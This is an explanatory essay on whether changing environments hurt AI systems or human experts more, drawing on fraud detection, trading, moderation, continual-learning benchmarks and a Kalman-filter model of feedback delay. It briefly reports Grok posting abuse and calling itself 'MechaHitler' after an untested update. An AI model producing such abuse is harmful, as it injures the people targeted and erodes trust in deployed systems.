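# Does a Changing Environment Slow AI More Than Human Experts?

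## How experience goes stale, and how to compare the loss

Fraud analysts, traders and content moderators learn largely from past cases, as do the AI systems that now do parts of their work. When the environment changes, some of what they learned stops being true. People and AI systems both do worse at first, then recover if they learn from the new cases. Which side loses more depends on the kind of change, the AI systems and people being compared, and the way the loss is measured.

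Suppose a fraud analyst at an online shop wrote rules to block orders placed by a script instead of a person clicking through pages, because for years such orders were a bad sign. The shop's fraud model learned from the same years of orders and gave them a high risk score. Now AI shopping agents buy things this way for honest customers. According to a 2026 post on the site of the Merchant Risk Council, a trade body for people who work in payments and fraud, some of the behaviour that fraud teams used to block outright is now normal commerce. TechRadar's *When AI agents start shopping for us* adds that agents tend to buy through a programming interface and skip the browsing that merchants use to judge a visitor. Both pieces are trade commentary and neither measures the damage, but the change they describe makes the analyst's rules and the model's scores wrong at the same time, because both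 are based on orders from before shopping agents.

The trader's case is similar. From 2000 to 2019 bonds tended to rise when stocks fell, so holding both gave some protection in a crash. That changed around the end of 2019, according to Adrian, Kramer and Malik's *Stock-Bond Diversification Offers Less Protection From Market Selloffs* (2026), and the two have since increasingly fallen together in sharp selloffs. According to *Empirical Evidence on the Stock Bond Correlation* (2024), people working in markets had little experience of this, except perhaps from the previous couple of years. Risk models built on data from the earlier decades have the same gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Rising Stock-Bond Volatility Correlation Is Undermining Global Risk Models* proposes that regulators make institutions recheck those models against the years since the pandemic instead of a pre-2013 baseline.

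Content moderators and toxicity classifiers, which are models that score comments for harmful content, both learn which words and targets mark abuse. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how abusive users then adopt coded language, pick new targets and look for ways around enforcement. A moderator who doesn't know a new code word misses the insult, and a classifier trained on last year's insults may score it as harmless.

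### What exactly has changed

The general name for this is *nonstationarity*, which means change over time in the patterns a learner has picked up from past experience. *Concept drift*, as used here, is the narrower case of a change in what the same evidence implies, written P(y | x), the probability of an outcome y given the evidence x. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) notes that most definitions in the research literature count any change in the joint distribution of evidence and outcomes as concept drift. Here, nonstationarity covers that broader idea.

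Concept drift can arise even when fraudsters do nothing new. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 automated orders a month, of which 600 are fraudulent. Honest customers' shopping agents then start placing another 5,000 a month. The fraudsters still place 600, but the chance that an automated order is fraudulent has fallen from 60% to 10%. A rule that blocks every automated order used to stop two honest orders for every three fraudulent ones, and now stops nine honest orders for every fraudulent one.

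In this example, the buyer's intent still makes an order fraudulent, and only the meaning of the surface sign has changed. Barboza and colleagues give a medical example with the same structure. Severely ill patients are more likely to get a certain treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of mild and severe cases shifts, the observed link between treatment and recovery shifts too, even though the treatment works as well as before. A person or program that relied on the surface link has more to relearn than one that had some grasp of the cause behind it.

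Nonstationarity can also do harm without concept drift. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, imagine a weather model trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter data. The relation between the readings and the weather has not changed, so what the model learned is still true, but its accuracy may fall because it has seen few cases like the new ones.

### Sudden, gradual, recurring and hostile change

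Sudden change is common where software is involved. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, all of them at the travel site Booking.com, point out that a change to a payment page or a registration form arrives all at once, when engineers deploy the new code. (Often the company first tries the change on a fraction of its users, which softens the edge.)

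Fraud tactics tend to change gradually. Fraudsters repeat the attempts that succeed and slowly drop the ones that fail, so old and new patterns overlap for a time. This makes the start of a change hard to see. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), the first few cases of a new pattern are easy to mistake for random noise. A learner can avoid reacting to noise by waiting for more cases, but will then adapt later to real changes.

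Recurring change brings back a pattern from the past, so old experience is worth keeping. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the example of the jump in fraud around Black Friday each year. An analyst who has worked through four Novembers has seen this jump before. It also appears in a model's training data if that data goes back a year or more, but not if it covers only the last ninety days.

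The line between sudden and gradual change is partly a matter of choice. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines a change as gradual if the difference over a chosen period stays below a chosen maximum. It seems sensible to base that period on how often the learner updates. A shift that takes six weeks is gradual for a model updated daily, but close to sudden for a department that reviews its rules once a quarter.

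Opponents also cause change by responding to the defence, which researchers call adversarial drift. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) distinguishes it from other drift because only the malicious cases change, the change depends on the classifier in use, and its purpose is to defeat that classifier. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports that soon after an online merchant adopts a new defence, fraudsters find another weakness or move elsewhere. Recovery therefore prompts the next change, and a defender who recovers in a week may have only a short time before the next attack.

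Hostile change is also awkward to study with stored data, because the fraudsters in an old data set were reacting to the defence in place at the time. They would have acted differently against another defence, whether human or machine.

### Which AI, and which people

"AI" covers at least three things that respond to change differently. A *fixed model* stays as it was when its training ended. *Retraining* updates a model's internal parameters using newer cases. A model can also use *fresh context*, which is new information it receives as text or data at the moment of use, without changing its parameters.

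The gap between a fixed model and a retrained one can be large. Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues (2021) write in *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* that a fraud model's performance declines rapidly without retraining. Xin and colleagues measured the same problem in content moderation. They trained a toxicity classifier on one collection of comments and tested it on another, DynaHate, which people had built with the help of a model to expose hard cases of hate speech. Without an update, the classifier caught 71% of the toxic comments. After a light update on selected examples, mostly ones it was likely to get wrong, it caught 85%. On a second test, with earlier and later comments from a single collection, the update raised the figure only from 85% to 88%. The second test is closer to the ordinary passage of time, and the first probably overstates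 how much a classifier would decline in a few months. Both updates used comments with known labels, which a platform may not have straight away.

Tax and colleagues say that e-commerce companies have the computing power to retrain their models every day. But the companies may have to wait to learn whether their recent decisions were right. This wait is called *feedback delay*, and in card fraud it can last weeks or months because the cardholder first has to dispute the charge.

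Fresh context is most familiar from language models, which can read this morning's news or the latest version of a policy before they answer, but it also works for ordinary classifiers. The fraud model of Mao and colleagues receives the details of each order along with recent fraud rates, calculated over a short and a long period. During training, the model learns how much weight to give a recent rise. When fraud jumps, the inputs and the score change, and the company has less need to retrain constantly. The method still depends on feedback, because calculating a recent fraud rate requires knowing which recent orders were fraudulent.

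*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating a small language model, Qwen3-8B, as its tasks and facts changed. Methods that rewrote the model's instructions instead of training it learned each new stage quickly and then did badly on later ones. One gained almost 40% on financial questions and lost nearly all of it after moving on to biology. Where facts had changed, reinforcement learning, which alters the parameters by rewarding good answers, adapted best. This ranking may not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026, because an 8-billion-parameter model is a weak guide to what they can do with good notes. The paper's distinction between slow trends and changed facts seems more durable. An updating method can handle one well and the other poorly, since following a trend means keeping whatever still holds and ignoring the noise of a single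 year, while correcting a fact means changing one belief and leaving the rest alone.

Human experts also need to be divided, into individuals and institutions. An individual learns from their own cases and from what colleagues pass on. An institution learns from the cases of many people, and it has written rules, training and, usually, its own models. In the fraud departments that Tax and colleagues describe, an investigator who notices an attack that the model misses can write a rule to catch it until the model can detect it. According to Nesvijevskaia and colleagues, bank specialists also refine their rules after discovering a new fraud method at a competing bank, so an institution can learn from a fraud that none of its own staff have seen. But while one expert can change their mind quickly, an institution may have to agree on the new rule, write it down and train people to use it.

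The answer can therefore depend on which AI system and which people or institutions one compares. A fixed model never recovers, so it will eventually have lost more than people who learn at all. A retrained model might easily beat the same people, though it can learn only as fast as new outcomes arrive. A language model given the text of a new rule can apply it to the next case, provided that somebody has noticed the change and written the rule. An institution that recovers quickly may do so because it uses a model, in which case the comparison is no longer between people and machines.

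### Three ways to measure the loss

Engineers who study power grids, airports and transport networks have a standard picture for this kind of problem. They plot performance over time, and a disruption appears as a dip. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, treat the depth of the dip, its duration and the area it encloses as separate quantities, and *Causal resilience curves* (2023) does the same for metro closures. The three carry over directly to learners:

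- The *size of the drop* is how far performance falls.
- *Recovery time* is the time from the change until performance is back at its earlier level.
- The *shortfall* is the performance lost after the change, added up over the whole recovery.

Suppose an AI gets 95% of cases right. When the environment changes, its accuracy falls immediately to 80%, then recovers at a steady rate over 2 weeks. A human team starts at 85%, also falls immediately to 80%, and recovers at a steady rate over 10 weeks. Plotted over time, each dip is a triangle, so the total loss is half the drop times the recovery time. The AI loses ½ × 15 × 2 = 15 point-weeks, where one point-week is one percentage point of accuracy lost for one week. The team loses ½ × 5 × 10 = 25 point-weeks. The AI therefore loses less in total, even though its accuracy drops three times as far.

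First-day errors and recovery time give opposite impressions of whether change hurts the AI or the team more. On the first day, the AI's errors have quadrupled, from 5 in 100 to 20, while the team's have risen by a third, but the AI recovers five times as quickly. Real recoveries rarely follow a straight line. If performance stays at the bottom before it starts to climb, each week of waiting adds the full drop to the shortfall.

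The measures also depend on where the analyst marks the start and the end, which is why Strzoda and colleagues want to automate the marking. Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, define recovery as the first moment when the error returns to its average before the change. On noisy data, a single lucky moment could meet that definition. Shaker and Hüllermeier's method, described in *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021), ends the recovery period earlier, once performance passes 95% of its normal level under the new conditions. Suppose that level is the same as before the change. The AI then has to reach 90.25, which takes about 1.4 weeks, and the team has to reach 80.75, which takes 1.5 weeks. The difference in recovery time almost disappears, even though the data are the same.

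The start of a change can be just as uncertain. Adrian and colleagues date the turn in the relationship between stocks and bonds to the end of 2019. The Bank for International Settlements studied a related quantity, the effect of inflation surprises on how the two move together, and found that it turned positive in mid-2021. The choice of date could change a trader's measured recovery time by a year and a half. Haug and colleagues say that few real-world data sets have a known date of change and that synthetic data still dominate the field.

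Another problem with "back at its earlier level" is that the new environment may be harder. When stocks and bonds fall together, bonds stop working as a hedge, so even a trader who understands this perfectly has less protection than before. Part of the loss then comes from the harder environment and would affect any learner, and only the rest comes from stale experience. Separating the two requires at least a rough estimate of how well a fully informed learner could do after the change.

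Finally, an AI can lose more than the team and still perform better. Suppose another AI falls from 95 to 86 and needs 12 weeks to recover. Its drop is 9 points and its shortfall is 54 point-weeks, so the change affects it more than the team by all three measures. Yet its worst day, at 86, is better than the team's best day, at 85, so a manager deciding who should do the work would choose this AI throughout its recovery.

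## The opposing arguments: people adapt from less, machines adapt from more

Most of the arguments about whether change hurts AI or human experts more come from a related dispute over how fast AI can learn to do real work in the first place. Some people think that experts adjust after a handful of new cases while AI systems need many, and that new cases in real jobs are slow and costly to get. Others think that AI systems will see far more cases than any expert and can share what they learn with every copy. Both claims can be true. A learner that needs a hundred times as many cases still recovers first if it gets them a thousand times as fast.

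### Learning by doing is slow where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy, partly because practice in the real world can be slow. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars have improved through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and the better data from that driving improves the software. But this has taken more than two decades, because a crash does far more harm than a lost game, so developers could expand each round of driving only cautiously.

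Some lessons come only from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, recalls a night when Waymo's driverless cars crowded into a parking lot and kept honking at one another, a situation a developer would be unlikely to think of testing for.

Narayanan and Kapoor add two obstacles that apply even where mistakes do little harm. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that employees have it but nobody has written it down for a model to read. Trial and error therefore has to happen separately in each sector, and perhaps in each organisation for complex tasks. Privacy concerns and rules on sensitive data in fields such as healthcare also limit how much one organisation's experience can help a model elsewhere.

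Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about developing AI applications. They don't discuss what happens when the experience a finished application learned from goes out of date, but their argument could be extended to that case roughly as follows. When the environment changes, some of what the application learned becomes false, so its developers have to repeat part of the loop. Each round is slow for the same reason as before, and a fix that works in one organisation may not work in another.

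The extension is only partly right. Updating a system should usually take less time than building it, because most of what it learned is still true. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need another two decades of development when a city adds bicycle lanes.

Costly mistakes also limit how people learn. If an online shop wants to find out which automated orders are now honest, it has to let some suspicious ones through, whether an analyst or a model learns from the results. If an analyst can learn from 20 orders and a model needs 2,000, the shop takes a hundred times the risk to train the model. If both need 20, the cost of mistakes gives the analyst no advantage. This part of the argument therefore depends on *data efficiency*, or how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

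### The broken leg

An older argument for human judgment comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared clinicians with simple formulas. Suppose a formula based on a professor's habits gives a high probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for past data to show their effect on cinema visits, so the formula has no input for them, but a person can infer without that data that he will probably stay home.

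Meehl nevertheless thought that formulas usually predict better. In a preface he added in 1996, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he reported that no more than 5% of 136 later studies favoured the clinician. One likely reason is that people see broken-leg exceptions where there are none.

In a small example, a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions, and in 3 of the cases a "broken leg" makes its answer wrong. An expert spots and corrects all 3. But the expert also overrules the formula in 10 ordinary cases, where it is right 80% of the time, and so corrects 2 wrong answers and spoils 8 right ones. In total the expert corrects 5 answers and spoils 8, so the formula would have done better alone.

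Now suppose a change in the environment puts a broken leg in 30 of the 100 cases. The expert again spots them all and makes the same 10 needless corrections, but gains 32 correct answers and loses 8. An expert whose hunches lower accuracy in an ordinary month could be very valuable in the first week after a change, provided they have heard about the change or worked it out. An analyst who doesn't know that honest customers now use shopping agents will make the same mistake as the formula.

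The advantage also fades when a change lasts. Such a change affects many cases, unlike one man's broken leg, and a company can eventually retrain its model on enough of them. Until then, the analyst can keep the drop smaller, which also reduces the shortfall.

Language models weaken Meehl's point further. His formula had a fixed list of inputs, so there was nowhere to enter the broken leg. Anyone can tell a language model about it in a sentence, and the model can then predict that the professor will stay at home. The remaining human advantage is mostly access to information. The professor's doctor knows about the leg before anyone enters it into a computer, and an analyst may hear over lunch that the web team is launching a new payment page tomorrow. If nobody gives the model this information, it can't take it into account any more than the formula could.

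### Employees learn on the job

Patel (2025), a podcaster who spent over a hundred hours trying to hand parts of the show's production to language models, argues that they don't improve with practice as an employee does. Patel's human editors notice small things, think about what the audience likes, and get better over the months. With a model, a user can only rewrite the instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one longer written notes.

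Models do learn something within a session. When Patel rewrites a few paragraphs of an essay a model drafted, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph improve, but the improvement disappears when the session ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this loss to the amnesia of a patient who cannot form new memories, though it also argues that models may begin to retain what they learn from use sooner than most people assume.

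In a later post, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the dinner called this a textbook problem that a model could easily learn. Patel answers that laboratories prepare their slides differently, and that building a separate training process for every small task of this kind isn't worthwhile.

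Patel writes about how workers become good at a job, so this argument also needs extending, though not as far. Suppose the laboratory switches to a different stain. A technician might adjust after a colleague has pointed out a few cells, while a specialised model would need newly labelled slides and someone to retrain it. But the technician also has to stop seeing the slides in the old way, and even a good learner may find that hard.

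Patel's description is partly out of date, because some AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) now keep notes and reusable procedures from one task to the next. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested such agents on 120 professional tasks, each made up of five assignments that build on one another. An agent had to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the 600 assignments, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. Across 17 systems, the feedback and second attempt raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points. These results reflect both learning and existing ability, since an agent that can't pass the first assignment never reaches the later ones, where it could show what it had learned.

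*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) separates the two, and some of its tasks also change partway through. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews with cryptic table and column names. Electronics prices are in whole cents, while other prices are in dollars. An agent that works this out early can answer later questions with fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false.

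The researchers run each system with its accumulated experience and again with a fresh start on every question. They divide the difference between the two scores by the most the system could have gained. For example, a system that scores 0.40 when fresh and 0.55 with experience, where 1 is perfect, has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in view, averaged 25.4% over six kinds of task. When the same model kept its own notes instead, it gained 18.2%.

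Stronger models have come out since, so the percentages are probably out of date. The method is still useful here because it measures how much experience helps or hurts an agent. Just after the tables change, an agent that relies on its old notes may do worse than the same agent without notes.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Replying below the post, an *AI 2027* co-author gave the end of 2028 as their date. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, developers first add a round of training on recent work every week, and later every day. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt also replied, describing the difference between how people and models learn as one of degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He said models can do the same through reinforcement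 learning, but they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt.

Judging one's own work could matter a great deal after the environment changes. An analyst or a model that still measures success by the old standard, such as the number of orders blocked, will mistake a bad result for a good one and learn the wrong lesson.

### Data efficiency can improve

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. If the world limits how fast anyone can learn to drive, that limit must be loose enough to allow this. The group suggests that self-driving cars took so long because their software was less data-efficient than a teenager. It expects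 data efficiency to rise with better algorithms and more computing power, and sees no reason for it to stop at the human level.

The driving example shows that people currently learn from fewer cases than machines do, which is an important point for the other side. This matters to a company whose fraud patterns changed this morning, because it has to recover with the models it has. It may not matter much for a forecast of the 2030s, since models could become more data-efficient by then.

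The comparison with the car also somewhat understates the human's experience. Before the ten or twenty hours of driving practice, a sixteen-year-old has spent sixteen years watching things move, many of them from a passenger seat. Experts facing a change similarly know a lot about customers, thieves and software that is still true after the change. Language models also have broad background knowledge from their training text, while a narrow fraud classifier has only its past orders. The human advantage in data efficiency may therefore be much smaller against a language model than against a classifier.

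Narayanan and Kapoor say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the reply mostly doesn't address their argument. In their view, many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so improving its design won't remove them. Each side seems right about a different part of the problem of stale experience. A more data-efficient fraud model needs fewer disputed payments to learn a new pattern, but it still has to wait for cardholders to dispute them.

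ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and the AI Futures Project also asks how data-efficient it would have to become to learn something useful from them all. Even a problem that comes up in one conversation in a million would appear a few hundred times a day, while a human adviser might never see it. Greenblatt similarly expects AI systems to make up for poor data efficiency by learning from far more data than a person could and then using what they learn in many places. On this view, machines could recover faster than people even if they never learned as much from a single case.

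But someone who asks a chatbot whether a payment request looks genuine may never come back to report that it was a fraud. The hundreds of conversations then provide a useful warning that people are asking about something new, but they don't show which answers were right.

### Pooled experience and identical copies

Volume helps most when all the cases reach a single learner. If a thousand copies of a model work in a thousand shops, a new fraud that hits each shop once a year turns up about three times a day across all of them. Patel, who is sceptical about today's models, thinks this would be an enormous advantage for AI systems that could learn on the job, because they could merge what their copies had learned. Human organisations also pool experience, as when a bank changes its rules after a fraud at a competitor, but much of the detail is lost because they share it through meetings, bulletins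 and gossip.

Pooling fails where organisations can't or won't share their data. Narayanan and Kapoor's points about privacy and tacit knowledge apply here, and Second Thoughts adds trade secrets. A hospital may have cases that another hospital's model needs but no lawful way to share them. A model that works in both hospitals but learns separately in each has no more experience to draw on than the staff there, so whether the model or the staff adapt faster again depends on how many cases each needs.

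It can also fail even when data is shared freely, if the change differs from place to place. For example, one laboratory might adopt a stain that makes macrophages darker than other cells, while another adopts one that makes them lighter. A model trained on slides from both, without labels showing which laboratory each came from, may learn to ignore darkness, whereas each laboratory's technicians need to learn only their own stain.

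Patel also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand less, and Patel doubts that the millionth would see anything important that all the others had missed. That seems right for a stable job. In a changing one, extra copies working in more places make it likely that one of them encounters something new sooner. Their value depends on whether the developer can find that case among millions of ordinary ones.

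Once the model has learned the lesson, a developer can give every copy the same update, while a fraud department has to train its analysts one group at a time. Copying even works for tacit knowledge. Second Thoughts describes Patel's idea that Google could one day make a million copies of AI systems equivalent to its best engineers, with their judgment and unwritten knowledge intact. A veteran moderator who has developed a feel for a new kind of abuse may need months to pass on even part of that skill to a trainee.

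Mistakes spread in the same way. The AI Futures Project recalls that an untested update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. The group uses the incident to show that companies release AI without much caution, but it also shows how widely one bad update can spread. Fifty copies of one model, given the same information, are likely to be wrong together, whereas in a department of fifty analysts, a few will probably have misread a change and a few others will have doubted the old rule for months.

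A single model for everyone also has to keep old knowledge wherever it still applies. If shopping agents become common in one country first, an update that trains the model to accept automated orders could let fraud through in all the others. Machine-learning researchers call the loss of earlier skills during new training *forgetting*. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied this problem using five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the ones still in production. Methods designed to prevent forgetting reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with a range of alternatives, including ordinary further training and a separate model for each configuration. The result is encouraging for shared models, but what these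 models had already learned stayed correct, so they only had to add to it.

People who are given a new version also don't necessarily use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their guide that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. This matters less when a model acts by itself. If it blocks payments, for example, an update takes effect on the next payment. But a moderator who only gets advice from a model has to notice that the advice has changed and decide whether to trust it.

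### Reading instead of retraining

A model can adapt without learning from new cases if it is given current information in its context. A moderation team may take a week to absorb a new forty-page policy, while a language model can read it in seconds and consult it for every decision that day. This removes much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on, because the model doesn't have to make the mistakes that led to the policy.

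Describing a change to a model works only if people can put the change into words. They can easily say that honest customers now use shopping agents, but they may not be able to describe the small signs by which an experienced analyst distinguishes a customer's agent from a fraudster's script. Patel's saxophone students are a fair comparison here. The person who describes the change will also often be an expert who has learned from the first few cases, so the model's quick recovery partly depends on people's ability to learn from little data.

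Written notes can also become outdated. Patel found that the coding tool Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. Reasons matter even more when the environment changes. If a note contains only "block automated orders", a reader can't tell when to stop blocking them. If it adds "because honest customers click through the pages", a person or a model told about shopping agents can see that the reason no longer holds.

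### When a veteran's experience expires

The last argument for AI is that a change can erase the advantage of the people at the top of a profession. Suppose a veteran gets 92% of cases right, a newcomer 80% and an AI system 88%. The company has good reason to keep the veteran. Then a change wipes out everything the veteran learned in twenty years, and the veteran's accuracy falls to the newcomer's 80%. If the same change takes the AI system down to 75% but it is back at 88% within a month, it may overtake the veteran for good, because the veteran could need years to rebuild the lead. In a job that changes every year, nobody can build up twenty years of useful experience.

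The argument depends on a veteran's experience being mostly patterns that can expire. Some of it surely is, but few real changes would put a veteran level with a beginner. For example, a moderator who has seen ten waves of coded insults also knows how such waves tend to start, and that knowledge may become more useful when an eleventh begins.

A trained model resembles a veteran expert, since everything in its parameters comes from the past. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), both pioneers of reinforcement learning, warn that a fixed AI system can become "maladapted to the changing world" around it. They want to replace such systems with agents that learn from one long stream of experience for as long as they are in use, and could therefore adjust to broken equipment or a pandemic.

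They also want these agents to learn more from what happens after a decision and less from experts who rate the decision in advance. This could help when past experience is out of date. If moderators don't yet know a new code word, a model that learns to match their ratings will learn to let the word through. A model that learns from what follows, such as complaints from the people insulted, might catch it before the moderators do. But complaints can also mislead, because abusive users can file them.

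Silver and Sutton are describing what they hope to build. They say language systems have so far carried over little or nothing from one conversation to the next, which is also Patel's complaint. Their best example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The checker could immediately verify whether a proof was valid, whereas feedback for a fraud model doesn't arrive until customers dispute their charges.

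A simulator doesn't solve this problem, because a simulated fraudster behaves as its programmers expect, and a change puts those expectations in doubt. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Khurram Javed, who founded a company together to build continually learning agents, think the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so agents have to keep updating their approximations of it. If they're right, an AI system can't prepare for every change in advance, and after each one it has to wait for real cases, just as people do.

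### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact, and the answers can differ from one job to the next.

- Who needs fewer new cases? The AI Futures Project and Patel both give people the advantage for now. They are thinking mostly of models that learn by training, though, and a language model that reads three well-explained examples might need no more than an expert does. A fair test would give both the same examples and the same background information.
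- Who gets the new cases sooner? A model that serves thousands of shops has an obvious lead, unless the first sign of trouble is a phone call from an angry customer to one analyst. Some waits are the same for everybody. Silver and Sutton accept that a new drug still needs real-world trials, however clever the AI that designed it.
- Who abandons the old rule? Having enough new cases doesn't help a learner that explains them away. Asawa and colleagues often saw AI systems stick to early wrong conclusions even after feedback had shown that their answers were wrong. People are hardly immune to this, and a veteran with a reputation built on the old rule has an extra reason to defend it.
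- Who may act on a revision? An analyst with some discretion can treat the next order differently, while a revised model may first have to pass tests or get a regulator's approval. There are good reasons for such checks. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which looked accurate in internal tests and then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. But many human experts have little discretion either, and a moderator who can see that a written policy is out of date may have to keep applying it until the company changes it.

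## Why late feedback can slow both

The four questions above are mostly about the learner. On a third view, feedback delay can hold people and machines back alike.

In research on recommender systems, which suggest things like books or films, Vernade, György and Mann (2020) argue in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* that learning becomes impossible when the environment changes about as fast as feedback arrives, because each observation is out of date before the learner gets it. For example, if fraudsters switch to a new scheme every 30 days and a shop learns the outcome of each order after 30 days, the shop only learns about schemes the fraudsters have already dropped. The paper is about algorithms and doesn't compare them with people, but its argument applies to any learner that has to wait for feedback.

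Some people who expect AI to far surpass humans accept part of this. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares faster thinking to a faster ride to the shops. If a shopping trip takes two hours on horseback and one hour choosing groceries, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the total only from three hours to an hour and twelve minutes. But the page argues that a more intelligent learner gets more from each experiment and can run more at once. How much that helps after a change depends on how much of the loss comes from waiting, and a simple model can estimate that share.

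### How much experience is still usable

Suppose new cases arrive at a rate a, and the cases a learner already has go stale at a rate d. The stock of usable cases grows until as many go stale each week as arrive, so it levels off at a/d. If a learner gets 1,000 cases a week and half of any batch is stale after 10 weeks, d is about 0.069 per week and the stock levels off at about 14,400 cases. For someone who sees 25 cases a week, the stock levels off at about 360.

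With a 10-week half-life, a newcomer has 97% as many usable cases after one year as a veteran has after twenty. Faster change shrinks every learner's stock of usable cases by the same proportion. If the half-life falls to 5 weeks, each stock halves, so a learner who had 40 times as many usable cases as another still does.

When feedback on a case arrives 10 weeks late, the case has already lost half its value, so the delay halves the stock. A learner could make up for this by collecting twice as many cases, which suggests that enough cases can offset any delay.

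That conclusion is too optimistic. In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on Reddit posts from different periods and measured how much current text would train it to predict the next word equally well. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was worth 50 megabytes of current text. They also prove that an ordinary discount rate can't describe this loss, because even an infinite amount of old data is worth only a limited amount of current data.

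Old cases are all out of date in the same way. A million orders from March give a very exact picture of March, but if fraudsters have changed their habits since then, another million from March won't show the change.

### Following a moving target

A better model has to let the target move. Suppose the fraudulent orders at an online shop have some average value, and the shop wants to know the current average so that it can check similar orders more closely. The average drifts as a *random walk*, which means that each day it moves up or down by a random amount, whatever it did before. The model needs four quantities:

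- q is the variance of the daily movement. If q = 1, the average typically moves by about $1 a day, and if q = 0.01, by about 10 cents.
- r is the variance of single orders around the average. If r = 100, an order typically differs from the average by about $10.
- n is the number of fraudulent orders the learner finds out about each day.
- D is the feedback delay in days.

Let P be the variance of the learner's error just after it has taken in a day's cases. By the next day the average has moved, so the variance has grown to P + q. The new cases provide a separate estimate with variance r/n. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance, and the precision of the result is the sum of the two. Once the error has settled down, it is the same after every update, so

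1/P = 1/(P + q) + n/r.

This simplifies to P² + qP − qr/n = 0, and the positive solution is

P = (−q + √(q² + 4qr/n)) / 2.

This updating method is called a *Kalman filter*, and *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) gives the general equations for its steady state. If all the random movements follow a normal distribution, no other method using the same cases has a smaller average squared error. The formula is therefore a limit on how well a person or a machine could do.

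*UltimateKalman* (2022) includes a simulation with q = 1, r = 100 and one case per step. The error variance falls quickly in the first few steps and then levels off, at about 9.5 according to the formula. The filter also tracked a quantity that rose by a steady 0.2 per step, even though its model was a random walk, so the method doesn't require exactly the right model of how the quantity moves.

When feedback arrives D days late, the newest outcomes reflect the average as it was D days ago. The average has since changed by D more random steps, each with variance q, so the error variance at the time of use is P + qD. *From Sensor to Processing Networks* (2020) derives a similar sum for continuous time.

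The table compares an AI that learns of 10,000 fraudulent orders a day with a person who learns of 25, with r = 100 for both.

| Learner and feedback delay | Error variance, slow drift (q = 0.01) | Error variance, fast drift (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no delay | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Person, no delay | 0.195 | 1.6 |
| AI, 30 days | 0.306 | 30.0 |
| Person, 30 days | 0.495 | 31.6 |
| Person, 3 days | 0.225 | 4.6 |

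The square root of each number is the typical error in dollars. For example, with fast drift and a 30-day delay, the AI is typically wrong by about $5.50.

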